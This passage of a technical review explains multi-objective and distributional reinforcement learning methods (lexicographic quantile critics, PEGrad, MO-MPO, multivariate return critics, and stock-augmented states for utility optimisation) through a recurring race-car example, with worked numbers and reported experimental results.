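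One network processes the agent's camera and laser data and has a separate output for each objective. Each output is an implicit quantile network (IQN), which is related to the quantile critic. An IQN takes any percentile as an input and estimates the return at that percentile, rather than storing a fixed set of particles.

To compare actions on one objective, the agent:

1. Puts the predicted returns on a standard scale.
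2. Builds an ideal profile by taking the best return that any action offers at each percentile.
3. Measures each action's average distance from this profile.
4. Treats two actions as equal if their distances differ by no more than a tolerance ε, and otherwise prefers the closer one.

This comparison reduces to comparing the actions' averages, although Abouelazm and colleagues call it quantile dominance and present it as a way to use the whole distribution. No action can exceed the ideal profile at any percentile, so an action's distance from the profile is the profile's average minus the action's average. The profile's average cancels when we compare two actions, provided that the standard scale is the same for all percentiles.

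The two energy plans from earlier, a gamble between 0 and 10 per cent of charge and a certain 5, show the effect. If the ideal profile is 5 in the lower half and 10 in the upper half, each plan differs from it by 2.5 on average. The agent would therefore treat the plans as equal, although the gamble may strand the car.

The ranking affects both driving and learning. The agent first compares all its actions on safety and removes those that are clearly less safe. It then compares on risk only the pairs that safety left undecided, and continues this way down the ranking. If two unranked objectives disagree about a pair of actions, both actions can stay. At least one action always remains, and the agent picks at random among those left.

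For the race car, suppose that attacking, following and saving energy score −0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 on safety, and that ε = 0.2. The car rules out attacking, which scores more than ε below the best option, and treats following and saving energy as equal because their scores differ by less than ε. It then compares those two on progress. If following scores 0.6 and saving energy scores −0.2, the car follows.

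During training, the update for an ordinary progress critic would use the next action that is best for progress, even if that action caused a crash. Here, the update for each objective's critic can use only next actions that survived the comparisons down to that objective's level, so the value of progress reflects what the agent is allowed to do.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained each agent with three random seeds and tested it on three junctions not used in training. The main baseline was an IQN trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards. The table gives percentages of test drives.

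| Agent | Success, light traffic | Success, medium | Success, heavy | Collisions, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 | 51.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 |
| One critic per objective, values averaged | 59.4 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 60.4 |
| Ranking, CVaR comparison, ε = 0.4 | 51.8 | 27.5 | 22.4 | 73.8 |
| Ranking, quantile dominance, ε = 0.4 | 76.3 | 58.0 | 45.5 | 51.2 |
| Ranking, quantile dominance, ε = 0.2 | 81.6 | 67.9 | 63.7 | 35.3 |

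The best agent clearly beats the weighted-sum baseline, and its advantage grows as traffic gets heavier, but it still crashes in more than a third of drives in heavy traffic. The baseline used a single weighting scheme from earlier work, so better weights might narrow the gap.

Halving the tolerance raised the success rate in heavy traffic by 18 percentage points. Using the ranking in training as well as in driving added only about 3 points in medium and heavy traffic and nothing in light traffic. The agent that used the ranking only to choose actions collided a little less often at all three traffic levels, though it left the road more often.

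Comparing actions by CVaR made the agent much worse. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to lost information about the distribution. But quantile dominance amounts to comparing averages, so it is more likely that estimates of the worst outcomes are noisy, or that the tolerance did not suit those estimates. The experiment is good evidence for ranking objectives, but it does not show that comparing whole distributions helps.

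### Saving energy without losing task performance

Priorities can also apply to the updates of the policy network. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves that objective fastest. Two objectives conflict if a step along one objective's gradient makes the other worse.

Qiu and colleagues look for the step closest to the lowest-priority gradient that does not harm any higher objective. Suppose the network has only two parameters, the task gradient is (2, 0) and the energy gradient is (−1, 3). Following the energy gradient would reduce the first parameter and harm the task, so the method removes that part and steps along (0, 3). This step saves energy but does not improve task performance. To keep training from stalling, they randomly choose how many of the top objectives to include in each update, so that updates regularly target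 every objective. The method outperformed two earlier methods in a two-dimensional navigation task.

Peri and colleagues developed a simpler method, PEGrad, for two objectives. It trains one critic for the task and another for energy use, and then updates the policy in three steps:

1. It computes the task gradient g and the energy gradient e.
2. It removes the part of e that lies along g, which leaves e′ = e − (g·e / g·g) g.
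3. It shrinks e′ if it is longer than g, and steps along g + e′.

In the example, e′ is (0, 3). Its length of 3 exceeds the task gradient's 2, so it shrinks to (0, 2), and the combined step is (2, 2). The agent improves at the task and saves energy in the same update, and the designer has no weight to tune. The guarantee is only approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of very small steps.

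PEGrad removes the overlap between the two gradients even when they agree. The researchers compared it with a version that removes the overlap only when the gradients conflict. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, that version reduced energy use so much that the robot fell over. The researchers suspect this happened because that version does not cap the size of the energy step.

The PEGrad paper measures energy as the total torque of the motors, which is roughly proportional to the current they draw. Across ten simulated walking, running, standing and sitting tasks, PEGrad used 64 per cent less energy on average than ordinary training, with similar task performance. On four of the six tasks with four-legged robots, it achieved a better combination of energy use and performance than training with any of the weights tested.

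The savings were smaller on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, where the comparison was with a carefully tuned energy penalty. PEGrad drew about 20 per cent less current when walking indoors, 25 per cent less on concrete and 8 per cent less on grass, but about 6 per cent more when standing. Outdoors the robots sometimes walked more slowly than instructed, which may explain part of the saving there.

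An agent rewarded for saving energy can also exploit whatever the task reward leaves out. In early trials, one robot raised its body as high as possible and took short, rapid steps, and another dragged two of its legs. An extra reward for moving like the robot's factory controller fixed this.

For the race car, PEGrad suits a team that wants to save energy only where it can do so without losing time or places. It is the wrong choice if the team would accept finishing a second later to have more charge left.

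### A separate limit on change for each objective

Weights, limits and tolerances all depend on the units of the rewards. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue that even a limit can be difficult to set, because it is often hard to know in advance how much effort a robot will need. Their algorithm, MO-MPO, is designed to avoid the dependence on units by having the designer set how much influence each objective has on the policy.

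The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. **Evaluate:** It trains one critic per objective to estimate the average return Qₖ(s,a) of the current policy.
2. **Improve:** For each objective k, it computes a new distribution over actions that favours those with high Qₖ. This distribution may differ from the current policy by no more than a limit εₖ.
3. **Combine:** It fits a single policy to all of these distributions, with a further limit on the total change.

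The limits use KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The improved distribution has the form

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s,a)/ηₖ)

where π is the current policy and the algorithm sets the "temperature" ηₖ so that the change stays within εₖ. A low temperature moves more probability to the best actions.

Suppose the car can attack or save energy, and currently does each half the time. Attacking is worth 1 place more than saving. If the limit for places is 0.111, the temperature is 1 and the improved distribution gives attacking a probability of 0.73. The energy critic gives saving a higher value, but its limit is only 0.020, so its improved distribution gives attacking a probability of 0.40. The single policy that fits both distributions best is their average, which attacks with probability 0.57. The car attacks slightly more often than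 before because places had the larger limit. The further limit in the third step may spread this change over several updates.

If the places reward is multiplied by ten, attacking is worth 10 more than saving, and at a temperature of 1 the car would attack almost every time. That would exceed the limit of 0.111, so the algorithm raises the temperature to 10. The difference in value divided by the temperature is still 1, so the improved distribution is unchanged. In a weighted sum, the same multiplication would make places count ten times as much.

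Abdolmaleki and colleagues confirmed this in two experiments. In a problem with three actions, they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. The weighted-sum agent switched to the best action for that objective even when it was meant to prefer the other objective, while MO-MPO's policies stayed the same. They then multiplied the energy penalty of a running humanoid by ten. The weighted-sum agent no longer ran well, but the MO-MPO agent still did.

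MO-MPO also had the larger hypervolume on the humanoid and on two tasks in which a robot hand had to avoid painful impacts. On a real robot arm inserting a peg into a hole, it improved at the task and reduced the force on the wrist at the same time, whereas the weighted sums learned one objective first and neglected the other. The exception was imitating recorded human movement, where the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume. In Deep Sea Treasure, MO-MPO found all ten optimal trade-offs and weighted sums found eight. This is little evidence about the blind spot, because the treasure values differed from Shah and Jeewa's and the researchers expected better-chosen weights to find all ten.

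Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend setting the limits between 0.001 and 0.1. The ratio between the limits determines the trade-off. Training is slow if the limits are too low and unstable if they are too high, because the policy then follows critics that are still inaccurate. The main task should have a larger limit than any penalty, or the agent may learn to do nothing. For the robot arm, they used 0.1 for inserting the peg and 0.05 for reducing force.

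"Distributional" in the title refers to these distributions over actions. The critics predict only average returns, so MO-MPO is not distributional in the sense used in the earlier sections.

However, ignoring the scale of the rewards lets a tiny difference influence the policy as much as a large one. If two actions differ by only a hundredth of a point of charge, the algorithm still lowers the temperature until the energy objective uses its full limit. The ratio of the limits also does not correspond to any particular utility function, so a team that knows a place is worth 3 seconds cannot specify this directly in MO-MPO. The team has to train a policy for each of several ratios and compare the results.

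## Learning the joint distribution of several returns

Separate critics for race time and energy each learn a marginal distribution, which describes how one return varies on its own. These marginals do not show whether the fast races are also the ones that drain the battery. The agent needs the joint distribution to determine that, because it gives the probability of every combination of returns.

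### When marginals are not enough

Suppose a race team wants its car to pass a rival and finish with enough charge, and scores each goal as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An all-or-nothing policy ends in (1, 1) or (0, 0), and an either-or policy ends in (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability for the two outcomes of each policy.

| | All-or-nothing | Either-or |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the rival | 1/2 | 1/2 |
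| Chance of enough charge | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 or 2 | always 1 |

The two policies have identical marginals, so separate critics cannot distinguish them. But a team that needs both results gets them in half its races with the all-or-nothing policy and in none with the either-or policy.

Multiplying the separate probabilities is valid only if the objectives are independent. Here it gives a 1/4 chance of double success for both policies, which is wrong for both. If three objectives each succeed in 90 per cent of races, all three can succeed together in anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent of races, and the marginals alone give no tighter bounds.

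*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a maze where the agent had to collect enough red, green and blue reward in the same run. One agent learned the joint distribution and chose the action with the best chance of meeting all three requirements. Two others learned only the marginal distributions; one added the three separate chances and the other multiplied them. The first agent met all three requirements clearly more often than the other two.

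The marginal distributions are enough if the utility is a sum of functions of one return each, such as a penalty for a slow race plus a penalty for low charge, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the returns depend on each other. They are also enough for limits that each apply to a single objective.

### The Bellman equation for vectors

The distributional Bellman equation also holds for vector returns. Its right-hand side defines the Bellman operator 𝒯, which turns one guess at the return distributions into the next:

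(𝒯Z)(s,a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′,A′)

All objectives share the same random next state, so their returns stay together as one outcome, which preserves the dependence between them. In the three-lap race from the first section, the reward for lap 1 was (−90, −4, +1) for time, energy and places. If one possible return for the remaining laps is (−181, −8, −1), the matching return for the whole race with γ = 1 is (−271, −12, 0).

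Zhang and colleagues extended the convergence guarantee for single returns to vectors of returns. For a fixed policy the operator is a contraction, meaning that each application multiplies the Wasserstein distance between any two guesses by at most γ. Repeated application therefore leads to the true distribution from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, the error halves about every 69 applications. A critic learns from its own predictions, so without a contraction its errors could feed back and grow.

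With γ = 1 the theorem no longer guarantees convergence. The iteration still converges if the race always ends within N steps, because N exact applications of the Bellman operator propagate returns from the finish back to the start and remove any dependence on the initial guess.

A practical critic also has to represent each new estimate of the joint distribution with a limited number of parameters, and this approximation can undo the contraction. Freirich, Meir and Tamar (2018) gave an early example of such a critic in *Distributional Multivariate Policy Evaluation and Exploration with the Bellman GAN*. A generator network turns random noise into possible return vectors. A discriminator network estimates the Wasserstein distance between these vectors and the targets r + γz′, and the generator learns to reduce it. In *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*,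 Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) object that the learned distance can be far from the true one, so the contraction proof provides little assurance about the trained networks.

### Why bins and quantiles break down

With C51's 51 bins for each objective, two objectives need 2,601 cells and three need 132,651, for every action in every state.

Quantiles require values that can be ordered, and vectors have no natural order. A quarter of races may finish in under 268 seconds, but "a quarter of races fall below this combination of time, energy and places" has no standard meaning, since one race may be faster and another may use less energy. Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, mention a recent extension by Yoo and colleagues that uses the Knothe–Rosenblatt map. The map handles the objectives one at a time, each conditional on the previous ones,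 so the resulting description of the distribution depends on the order in which the designer puts them.

### Particles and maximum mean discrepancy

MD3QN, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, stores 200 equally weighted particles for each action. Each particle is a complete return vector, so three objectives take 600 numbers per action. The algorithm compares sets of particles by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

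MMD²(P,Q) = E[k(X,X′)] − 2E[k(X,Y)] + E[k(Y,Y′)]

X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The kernel k measures the similarity of two vectors and is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²) and the two policies from the table, the average similarity is 0.57 within either policy's outcomes and 0.37 between the two policies' outcomes. MMD² is therefore 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 + 0.57 = 0.40, although the marginals are the same.

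An update has three steps:

1. For an observed transition from s to s′ with reward r, the agent selects the next action a′ with the highest average total return.
2. It turns every particle z′ stored for (s′,a′) into a target r + γz′.
3. It moves the particles for (s,a) a small step in the direction that reduces MMD². The middle term pulls them towards the targets, and the first term pushes them apart so that they do not all settle on one outcome.

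Zhang and colleagues add up 17 Gaussian kernels of very different widths, because a single width can miss differences much smaller or larger than itself. In one maze, the discrepancy between the learned and true distributions was 0.026 with the wide range of widths and 1.348 with a narrow one. The scale of the rewards matters for the same reason. A difference of several seconds would outweigh a difference of one finishing place, so the designer of a race car should first put the objectives on comparable scales.

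To test accuracy, Zhang and colleagues ran a random policy in three mazes that the agent saw only as images. In one maze two rewards were mutually exclusive, in another they always occurred together, and in the third four rewards were related in more complicated ways. After 1.25 million frames, the particles closely matched samples of the true returns in all three mazes.

The results for playing games were weaker. On six Atari games with rewards split by source, MD3QN matched or beat a method that learns a separate average return for each source. On several of them, it did not beat MMDQN, which learns only the distribution of the total return. Zhang and colleagues suspect that good play in these games does not depend on the joint distribution. This is plausible because the agent still chose the action with the highest average total return.

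### Proofs of convergence and negative weights

The contraction theorem covers the exact operator but not the particle updates. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) closes part of this gap by showing that the operator also contracts in MMD if the kernel comes from a distance ‖x − y‖^α with α between 0 and 2. The contraction factor is γ^(α/2), or 0.995 for γ = 0.99 and α = 1. The result does not cover the Gaussian kernels that MD3QN uses.

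They then analysed a particle method that requires a simulator. For each state, it draws m next states, picks one random particle z′ from each, and stores the m values r + γz′. With high probability, the error falls roughly as 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times as many particles, whatever the number of objectives. The proof does not extend to particles moved by gradient descent, as in MD3QN, because these can get stuck in a poor arrangement that no small move improves.

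Wiltzer and colleagues also generalised the categorical critic. Its fixed support points become return vectors, which need not form a grid. When new outcomes fall between these points, the critic projects the updated distribution onto them by choosing the weights that minimise the MMD between the two distributions. The updates converge if the transition probabilities are known. But on a fine grid, halving the error bound takes about 16 times as many points for two objectives and 64 times as many for three.

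Learning from experience is harder because the agent observes one next state at a time and averages the projected results over many visits. This average is correct only if projecting and averaging gives the same result in either order. That is true for one objective but not for two or more, which is why the standard analysis of categorical learning fails for several objectives.

In the counterexample, the fixed points are the 16 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 3. The return is (1.5, 1.5) with probability 0.8 and (2.5, 0) with probability 0.2. Projecting this distribution onto the fixed points puts a weight of 0.206 on (2, 1), but projecting the two outcomes separately and then mixing the results puts 0.241 there.

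The order of projecting and averaging can matter because probabilities cannot be negative. The closest fit would sometimes use a negative weight, and forbidding it distorts the fit by an amount that varies between distributions. Wiltzer and colleagues allow negative weights and require only that the weights add up to 1, so the result is a signed measure. The order then makes no difference, and they proved that learning from sampled transitions converges with probability 1.

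A race team cannot interpret a negative probability, but the designer can convert the final weights to the nearest ordinary probability distribution. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, this conversion raises the error bound by only half a per cent.

They compared this critic with MD3QN's particles on 100 small random problems. A joint distribution also determines the return distribution for every weighted sum of the objectives, so they tested the predictions on weights not used in training. With two objectives, the categorical critic improved sharply with more points. MD3QN did well with few particles but improved little with more, probably because the particles got stuck. With three objectives, the categorical critic could still outperform MD3QN but needed far more points.

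In another of their examples, a car drives to a parking space and passes an obstacle on the left or on the right. Its average sideways position is zero, the same as if it had driven straight through the obstacle, so the average can't distinguish the two cases. Both critics, trained on images, learned that the car never drives through the obstacle.

### Learning from recorded races

A team may want to use recordings from one driver to predict the results of a different policy without trying it on the track. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (Mohammadi, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) introduces a method for this called KE-DRL. It represents a return distribution by its kernel mean embedding, the function E[k(Z,·)], which is an average of smooth bumps centred on the possible returns.

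KE-DRL places bumps at fixed return vectors and learns how their heights depend on the state and action. It fits the heights so that the embedding of Z(s,a) is as close as possible to the embedding of R + γZ(S′,A′). Because the data were recorded under an old policy, it weights each recorded next action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the driver attacked in 20 per cent of such situations and the new policy would attack in 50 per cent, recorded attacks get a weight of 2.5. This correction fails if the driver never attacked in such situations, because there are no recorded attacks to weight.

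Setting all heights to zero would satisfy the equation exactly, so the method adds a penalty that pushes their sum towards 1. The heights can be negative, and recovering probabilities from them requires a further calculation.

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently smooth return distributions, only the true distribution satisfies the embedded equation exactly. They also bounded the Wasserstein error by a constant times the remaining mismatch raised to the power (r − 1)/(d + 2r), where d is the number of objectives and r is the order of a moment that must stay bounded. For d = 3 and r = 3 the power is 2/9, so a mismatch ten times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of only 1.7. The theorem does not cover the fitted estimate, whose heights can be negative, and they state that they have no complete error bound for it. They checked the embeddings against simulated returns and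 applied the method to hotel searches on Expedia.

The standard version also assumes that, for a given state and action, the reward is uncorrelated with the part of the next state that affects future returns. An overtaking attempt breaks this assumption because success brings both the reward and a better position. For such cases, the paper describes a variant that keeps each reward paired with its next state.

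### Comparing distributions one direction at a time

Computing an exact Wasserstein distance in several dimensions, with n particles on each side, can take time that grows as n³ log n. In one dimension, sorting the particles is enough. Debes and Tuytelaars therefore project the return vectors onto L random directions, compare the two sets of projected numbers in each direction and average the results. This takes about L × n log n operations. For 1,000 particles and 100 directions, that is roughly 10,000 times fewer operations than the exact distance needs, ignoring constant factors.

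The all-or-nothing and either-or policies have the same distribution of returns along each axis. Projected onto the diagonal, the return is either 0 or 1.41 under the all-or-nothing policy and always 0.71 under the either-or policy, so a sliced comparison distinguishes them.

The choice of one-dimensional distance matters because a standard update uses a single sampled next state. Suppose the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each update samples only one of the two. If the particles minimise the squared Wasserstein distance to each sampled target, they all end up at 0.5, which preserves the mean but loses the spread. The Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities, and squared MMD both avoid this bias. Sliced MMD is slower, at L × n².

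Debes and Tuytelaars proved that if the distributional Bellman update contracts a one-dimensional distance, it also contracts the sliced version of that distance, provided all objectives share one discount factor. A team may instead want a separate discount for each objective, say 0.9 for places and 0.99 for energy, or want one objective's future return to count towards another. The update then becomes R + ΓZ(S′,A′), where Γ is a matrix.

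For some of these matrices, neither ordinary slicing nor MMD with the usual kernels shrinks errors at the rate expected from the size of Γ. The matrix stretches some directions more than others, so an average over directions may not shrink at that rate. Max-slicing restores the guarantee by using only the direction in which the two distributions differ most. But it also brings back the bias, because that direction depends on the sampled target. Debes and Tuytelaars leave open whether any distance that is practical to compute avoids both problems.

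They first tested the distances on a chain of states where each state has its own reward component. With one sampled next state per update, the Wasserstein and max-sliced critics were much less accurate than the unbiased ones. With nearly exact targets, the difference largely disappeared. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, sliced Cramér and sliced MMD were about as accurate as ordinary MMD.

Sliced Cramér also did well on Atari, and the paper recommends it as the default. Surprisingly, agents with the biased sliced Wasserstein critic played very well too. Like the MD3QN results, this suggests that agents that choose actions by average return need accurate averages more than accurate distributions.

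### Events rarer than one particle

Each of 128 equally weighted particles carries a probability of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the car's battery runs flat in one race out of 200, the probability is 0.005, or 0.64 of a particle. The critic can therefore assign this event only a probability of 0 or at least 0.0078, whatever the training loss. Haußmann and Kandemir call this limit the resolution floor.

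The floor also affects CVaR, the average over the worst runs. With 128 particles, the CVaR at 0.1 per cent is the worst particle. If no particle represents the flat battery, the estimate leaves it out.

In theory, 200 particles are enough for one to represent a flat battery, which has probability 0.005. In experiments, particle critics needed about 10/p particles to locate an event of probability p, or 2,000 for the flat battery. Averaging over time can also help. If one of 128 particles represents the event in 64 per cent of updates and none does in the rest, the long-run average is 0.64/128 = 0.005, though the critic is wrong at any given moment.

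### Score fields and Stein particles

To get below the floor, Haußmann and Kandemir's method, SV-DRL, learns a smooth description of the distribution from which the agent can draw as many samples as it needs. It trains a network to predict the score, the direction in which the probability density of the return rises most steeply relative to its current value. For each of several noise levels σ, the network receives a target y = r + γz′ with noise σε added, where ε is a random vector, and learns to output −ε/σ, which points back towards the clean target.

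The score has its own Bellman equation. With a single possible next step it is

s_σ(y; s,a) = (1/γ) s_{σ/γ}((y − r)/γ; s′,a′)

where s_σ is the score at noise level σ. The noise level changes because discounting shrinks the noise along with the return. A second loss term trains the network to satisfy this equation.

To draw a return vector, the sampler starts from random noise and follows the scores in small steps while the noise level falls, as diffusion-based image generators do. Among 100,000 draws, an event with probability 0.005 should appear about 500 times. SV-DRL also keeps a small set of "Stein particles" for quick decisions. These particles move along the scores and repel each other, and a final step matches their mean and spread to those of the targets.

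For a fixed policy and bounded returns, the sampler's Wasserstein error after K rounds is at most γᴷ times the initial error, plus ε_gen/(1 − γ), where ε_gen is the error added in each round. This bound does not depend on the number of particles, but it is loose. The part checked on trained networks was 4.4 to 34 times larger than the actual error, so the bound cannot certify a probability as small as 0.005.

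Haußmann and Kandemir built a chain problem with two objectives and a catastrophe that occurs with probability 0.002, 0.005 or 0.01. With 128 particles each, SV-DRL was more accurate than the best particle critic in all 60 rare-event comparisons, typically by a factor of five. Against critics with 512 particles, which needed similar computing power, it was more accurate in 40 of the 60 comparisons. In the harder of the two tests with a probability of 0.005, its estimate was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the particle critics were off by a factor of more than 100.

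A large particle critic can still estimate the severity of the catastrophe more accurately. With 2,048 particles, a sliced Wasserstein critic had a CVaR error of 0.30 at the 0.1 per cent level, against 6.9 for SV-DRL, though SV-DRL estimated the probability of the catastrophe slightly better.

Score fields do worse when returns take only a few distinct values, or when clusters of returns lie far apart compared with their width. The score then changes so abruptly between clusters that a network cannot fit it well. In a resource-gathering task with such returns, the sampler failed, but SV-DRL's Stein particles were more accurate than the other critics. SV-DRL therefore reports the particles when the gap between clusters is more than six times their width, or when a cluster is narrower than the smallest noise level, and reports the sampler's draws otherwise.

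The results also depend on computing power. On four problems whose returns form a single cluster, SV-DRL beat the other particle critics as originally specified but lost all four comparisons when those critics were given 4,096 particles. On four simulated robots, its returns were similar to a standard algorithm's, but its predicted distribution was the most accurate on three. Part of SV-DRL's advantage comes from choosing next states in proportion to their probabilities instead of purely at random. This method also improved every other particle critic that Haußmann and Kandemir tested.

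### Choosing a critic

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The utility adds a separate score for each objective | One ordinary distributional critic per objective | Gives no information about combinations |
| Two objectives with known ranges | Fixed points with signed weights | The number of points grows quickly with more objectives |
| Three or more objectives | Particles with the sliced Cramér distance | Cannot represent events rarer than one particle |
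| Different discounts for different objectives | Max-slicing, with many sampled next states per update | Biased if each update uses one next state |
| Recorded data only | Kernel embeddings | Needs data on the actions the new policy would take |
| Rare events among continuous returns | Score field with a sampler | Needs more computation and fails on widely separated outcomes |

The race car starts behind two rivals, so with γ = 1 it gains 0, 1 or 2 places in a race. Because these values are discrete, a score field is a poor fit for the full distribution of time, energy and places. Particles trained with the sliced Cramér distance are a better starting point. A few hundred particles are enough if the team cares mainly about common outcomes, but it should plan for about 2,000 if it also cares about a battery that runs flat in one race out of 200. Storing 2,000 particles takes 6,000 numbers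 per action, less than a twentieth of the grid's 132,651. Slicing also takes less computation than MMD at this size, because MMD would compare about four million pairs of particles and targets in every update.

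## Training one policy for a known utility function

A team that knows its utility function can train a single policy for it. If the team wants the highest average utility over single runs (ESR), a standard agent may fail however long it trains, because the best next action can depend on how much time or energy the run has already used. Ordinary learning and planning algorithms work if the agent also receives a running record of its rewards as input.

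### Why the current state is not enough

Suppose a race has two stages. In the first, a rival's move makes the car use either 4 or 7 units of energy, with equal probability. In the second, the car can use 6 units to attack both rivals and gain two places, or 3 units to attack one and gain one place. The places count only if the car uses at most 10 units in total.

| Energy used in stage 1 | Attack both rivals | Attack one rival |
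|---|---|---|
| 4 | total 10, utility 2 | total 7, utility 1 |
| 7 | total 13, utility 0 | total 10, utility 1 |

The best plan is to attack both rivals after using 4 units and one rival after using 7. Its average utility is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

Now suppose the second stage looks the same to the policy in both cases, because its input does not include the energy used. It must then attack both rivals with the same probability p in both cases, and its average utility is

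½[2p + (1 − p)] + ½(1 − p) = 1

The result is 1.0 for every p, so randomising does not help.

The record matters because the utility is non-linear. With a weighted sum, the energy already used lowers the utility of every option by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. With an exponential utility, it multiplies every option by the same positive number, since e^(x + y) = e^x × e^y. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Marthe, Garivier and Vernade that, for a single undiscounted return over a limited number of steps, dynamic programming can optimise only these two kinds of utility without a record. (Dynamic programming finds the best actions by working backwards from later states to earlier ones.)

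*Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2021) gives a human example. Before the 2008 crash, investment bankers had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on their results. After a loss, they could still earn the bonus only by following an increasingly risky strategy.

The state may already contain some of the record. If the race car always starts with a full battery, the remaining charge shows how much energy the car has used, and the rivals' positions show how many places it has gained. But the state from the first section does not include elapsed time, so the designer would have to add it for a utility that depends on a target time.

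### Keeping a stock of past rewards

The running record is called the stock. In its simplest form it is the discounted sum of the rewards so far, with one number per objective:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + γᵗrₜ, starting from z₀ = 0

Röpke, Roijers and colleagues prove in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Environments with a Distributional Critic* that the state and this record are enough to find an optimal policy under ESR when runs have limited length. The agent does not need the full history, because what happens next depends only on the state, and the utility depends only on the total. If γ is below 1, the agent also needs to know the time step, because the next reward is weighted by γᵗ.

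Ávila Pires and colleagues use a version that makes the time step unnecessary for many utilities:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as the next one. At every step,

c₀ + return of the whole run = γᵗ(cₜ + return still to come)

The agent can therefore compare actions by the sum of its current stock and its future return, provided that multiplying all outcomes by γ does not change their ranking.

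The designer chooses the starting stock c₀. In the two-stage race, with γ = 1 and a reward of minus the energy used, setting c₀ to 10 makes the stock equal to the remaining energy budget. After the first stage the stock is 6 or 3, and the car has enough energy to attack both rivals only if the stock is at least 6. The same policy can handle a budget of 12 if c₀ is set to 12 and its training included such values.

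### Turning the utility into an ordinary reward

Once the stock is part of the state, the designer can define a single reward whose average total is the ESR score. The simplest choice is to give no reward until the end of the run and then give a reward of u(z) for the final stock. Röpke and colleagues prove this reduction correct. Any discount in the learning algorithm needs care, because if the final utility is negative, a car can improve its discounted score by finishing later.

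A reward that arrives only at the end is also hard to learn from. The designer can instead pay the change in utility at every step:

reward at step t = γ⁻ᵗ[u(zₜ₊₁) − u(zₜ)]

A standard algorithm multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the factor in front. Over T steps the sum is

[u(z₁) − u(z₀)] + [u(z₂) − u(z₁)] + … + [u(z_T) − u(z_(T−1))] = u(z_T) − u(z₀)

Each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the final utility minus the starting utility u(z₀). The starting utility is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest average sum also has the highest average final utility. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, uses this reward with standard algorithms to train a set of policies.

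This example uses the three-lap race from the first section with γ = 1. The utility is the number of places gained, minus 1 for every point of charge above 10.

| | Charge used so far | Places gained so far | Utility so far | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Lap 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lap 3 | 12 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The new rewards add up to −2, the utility of the whole race. The agent receives the penalty on the lap where it overspends.

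The factor γ⁻ᵗ becomes a problem in long runs. At γ = 0.99 it reaches about 23,000 after 1,000 steps, so a utility change of 1 at that point produces a reward of about 23,000. It would be hard for a network to fit both rewards of that size and early rewards close to 1. Setting γ to 1 removes the factor, but Ávila Pires and colleagues report that agents of the DQN family tend to perform poorly without discounting.

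For some utilities, their own stock avoids the large rewards. If the utility is f(x) = min(x, 0), which penalises only a shortfall, the new reward f(cₜ + rₜ) − f(cₜ) is never larger in magnitude than the original reward. The stock grows instead, because the update divides it by γ at every step.

### What distributional dynamic programming can optimise

An agent trained on the telescoping reward learns only the average of one utility. Distributional dynamic programming, the method of Ávila Pires and colleagues, learns the return distribution for every state and stock, and uses the utility only to compare actions. One version, distributional value iteration, repeats three steps:

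1. For each state, stock and action, it combines the reward with the distributions predicted for the next states.
2. It adds the current stock to every possible return, applies the utility and averages the results.
3. It keeps the distribution of the action with the highest average utility.

If every run ends within n steps, n rounds are enough to find an optimal policy. If runs never end and rewards are discounted, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to γⁿ.

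These guarantees require the goal to meet two conditions. First, if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain so when the starting point is random. Every expected utility meets this condition. Second, multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a ranking. For endless runs, the proof also requires that a small change in the return distribution changes the score by at most a proportionate amount. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that the first two conditions are necessary, but it is not known whether the third is.

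In the table, x is the starting stock plus the return, so a target of 270 corresponds to a starting stock of −270.

| Goal | Utility | Limited runs, γ = 1 | Limited runs, γ < 1 | Endless runs, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | x | yes | yes | yes |
| Return close to a target | minus the distance from x to 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Small shortfall below a target | min(x, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
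| Small squared distance to a target | −x² | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| High chance of beating a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | can fail |
| High chance of beating a target by a margin m | 1 if x > m, otherwise 0 | yes | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The last goal fails the second condition because discounting can push a return below the margin. The designer can avoid this by subtracting the margin from the starting stock, which turns the goal into the one above it.

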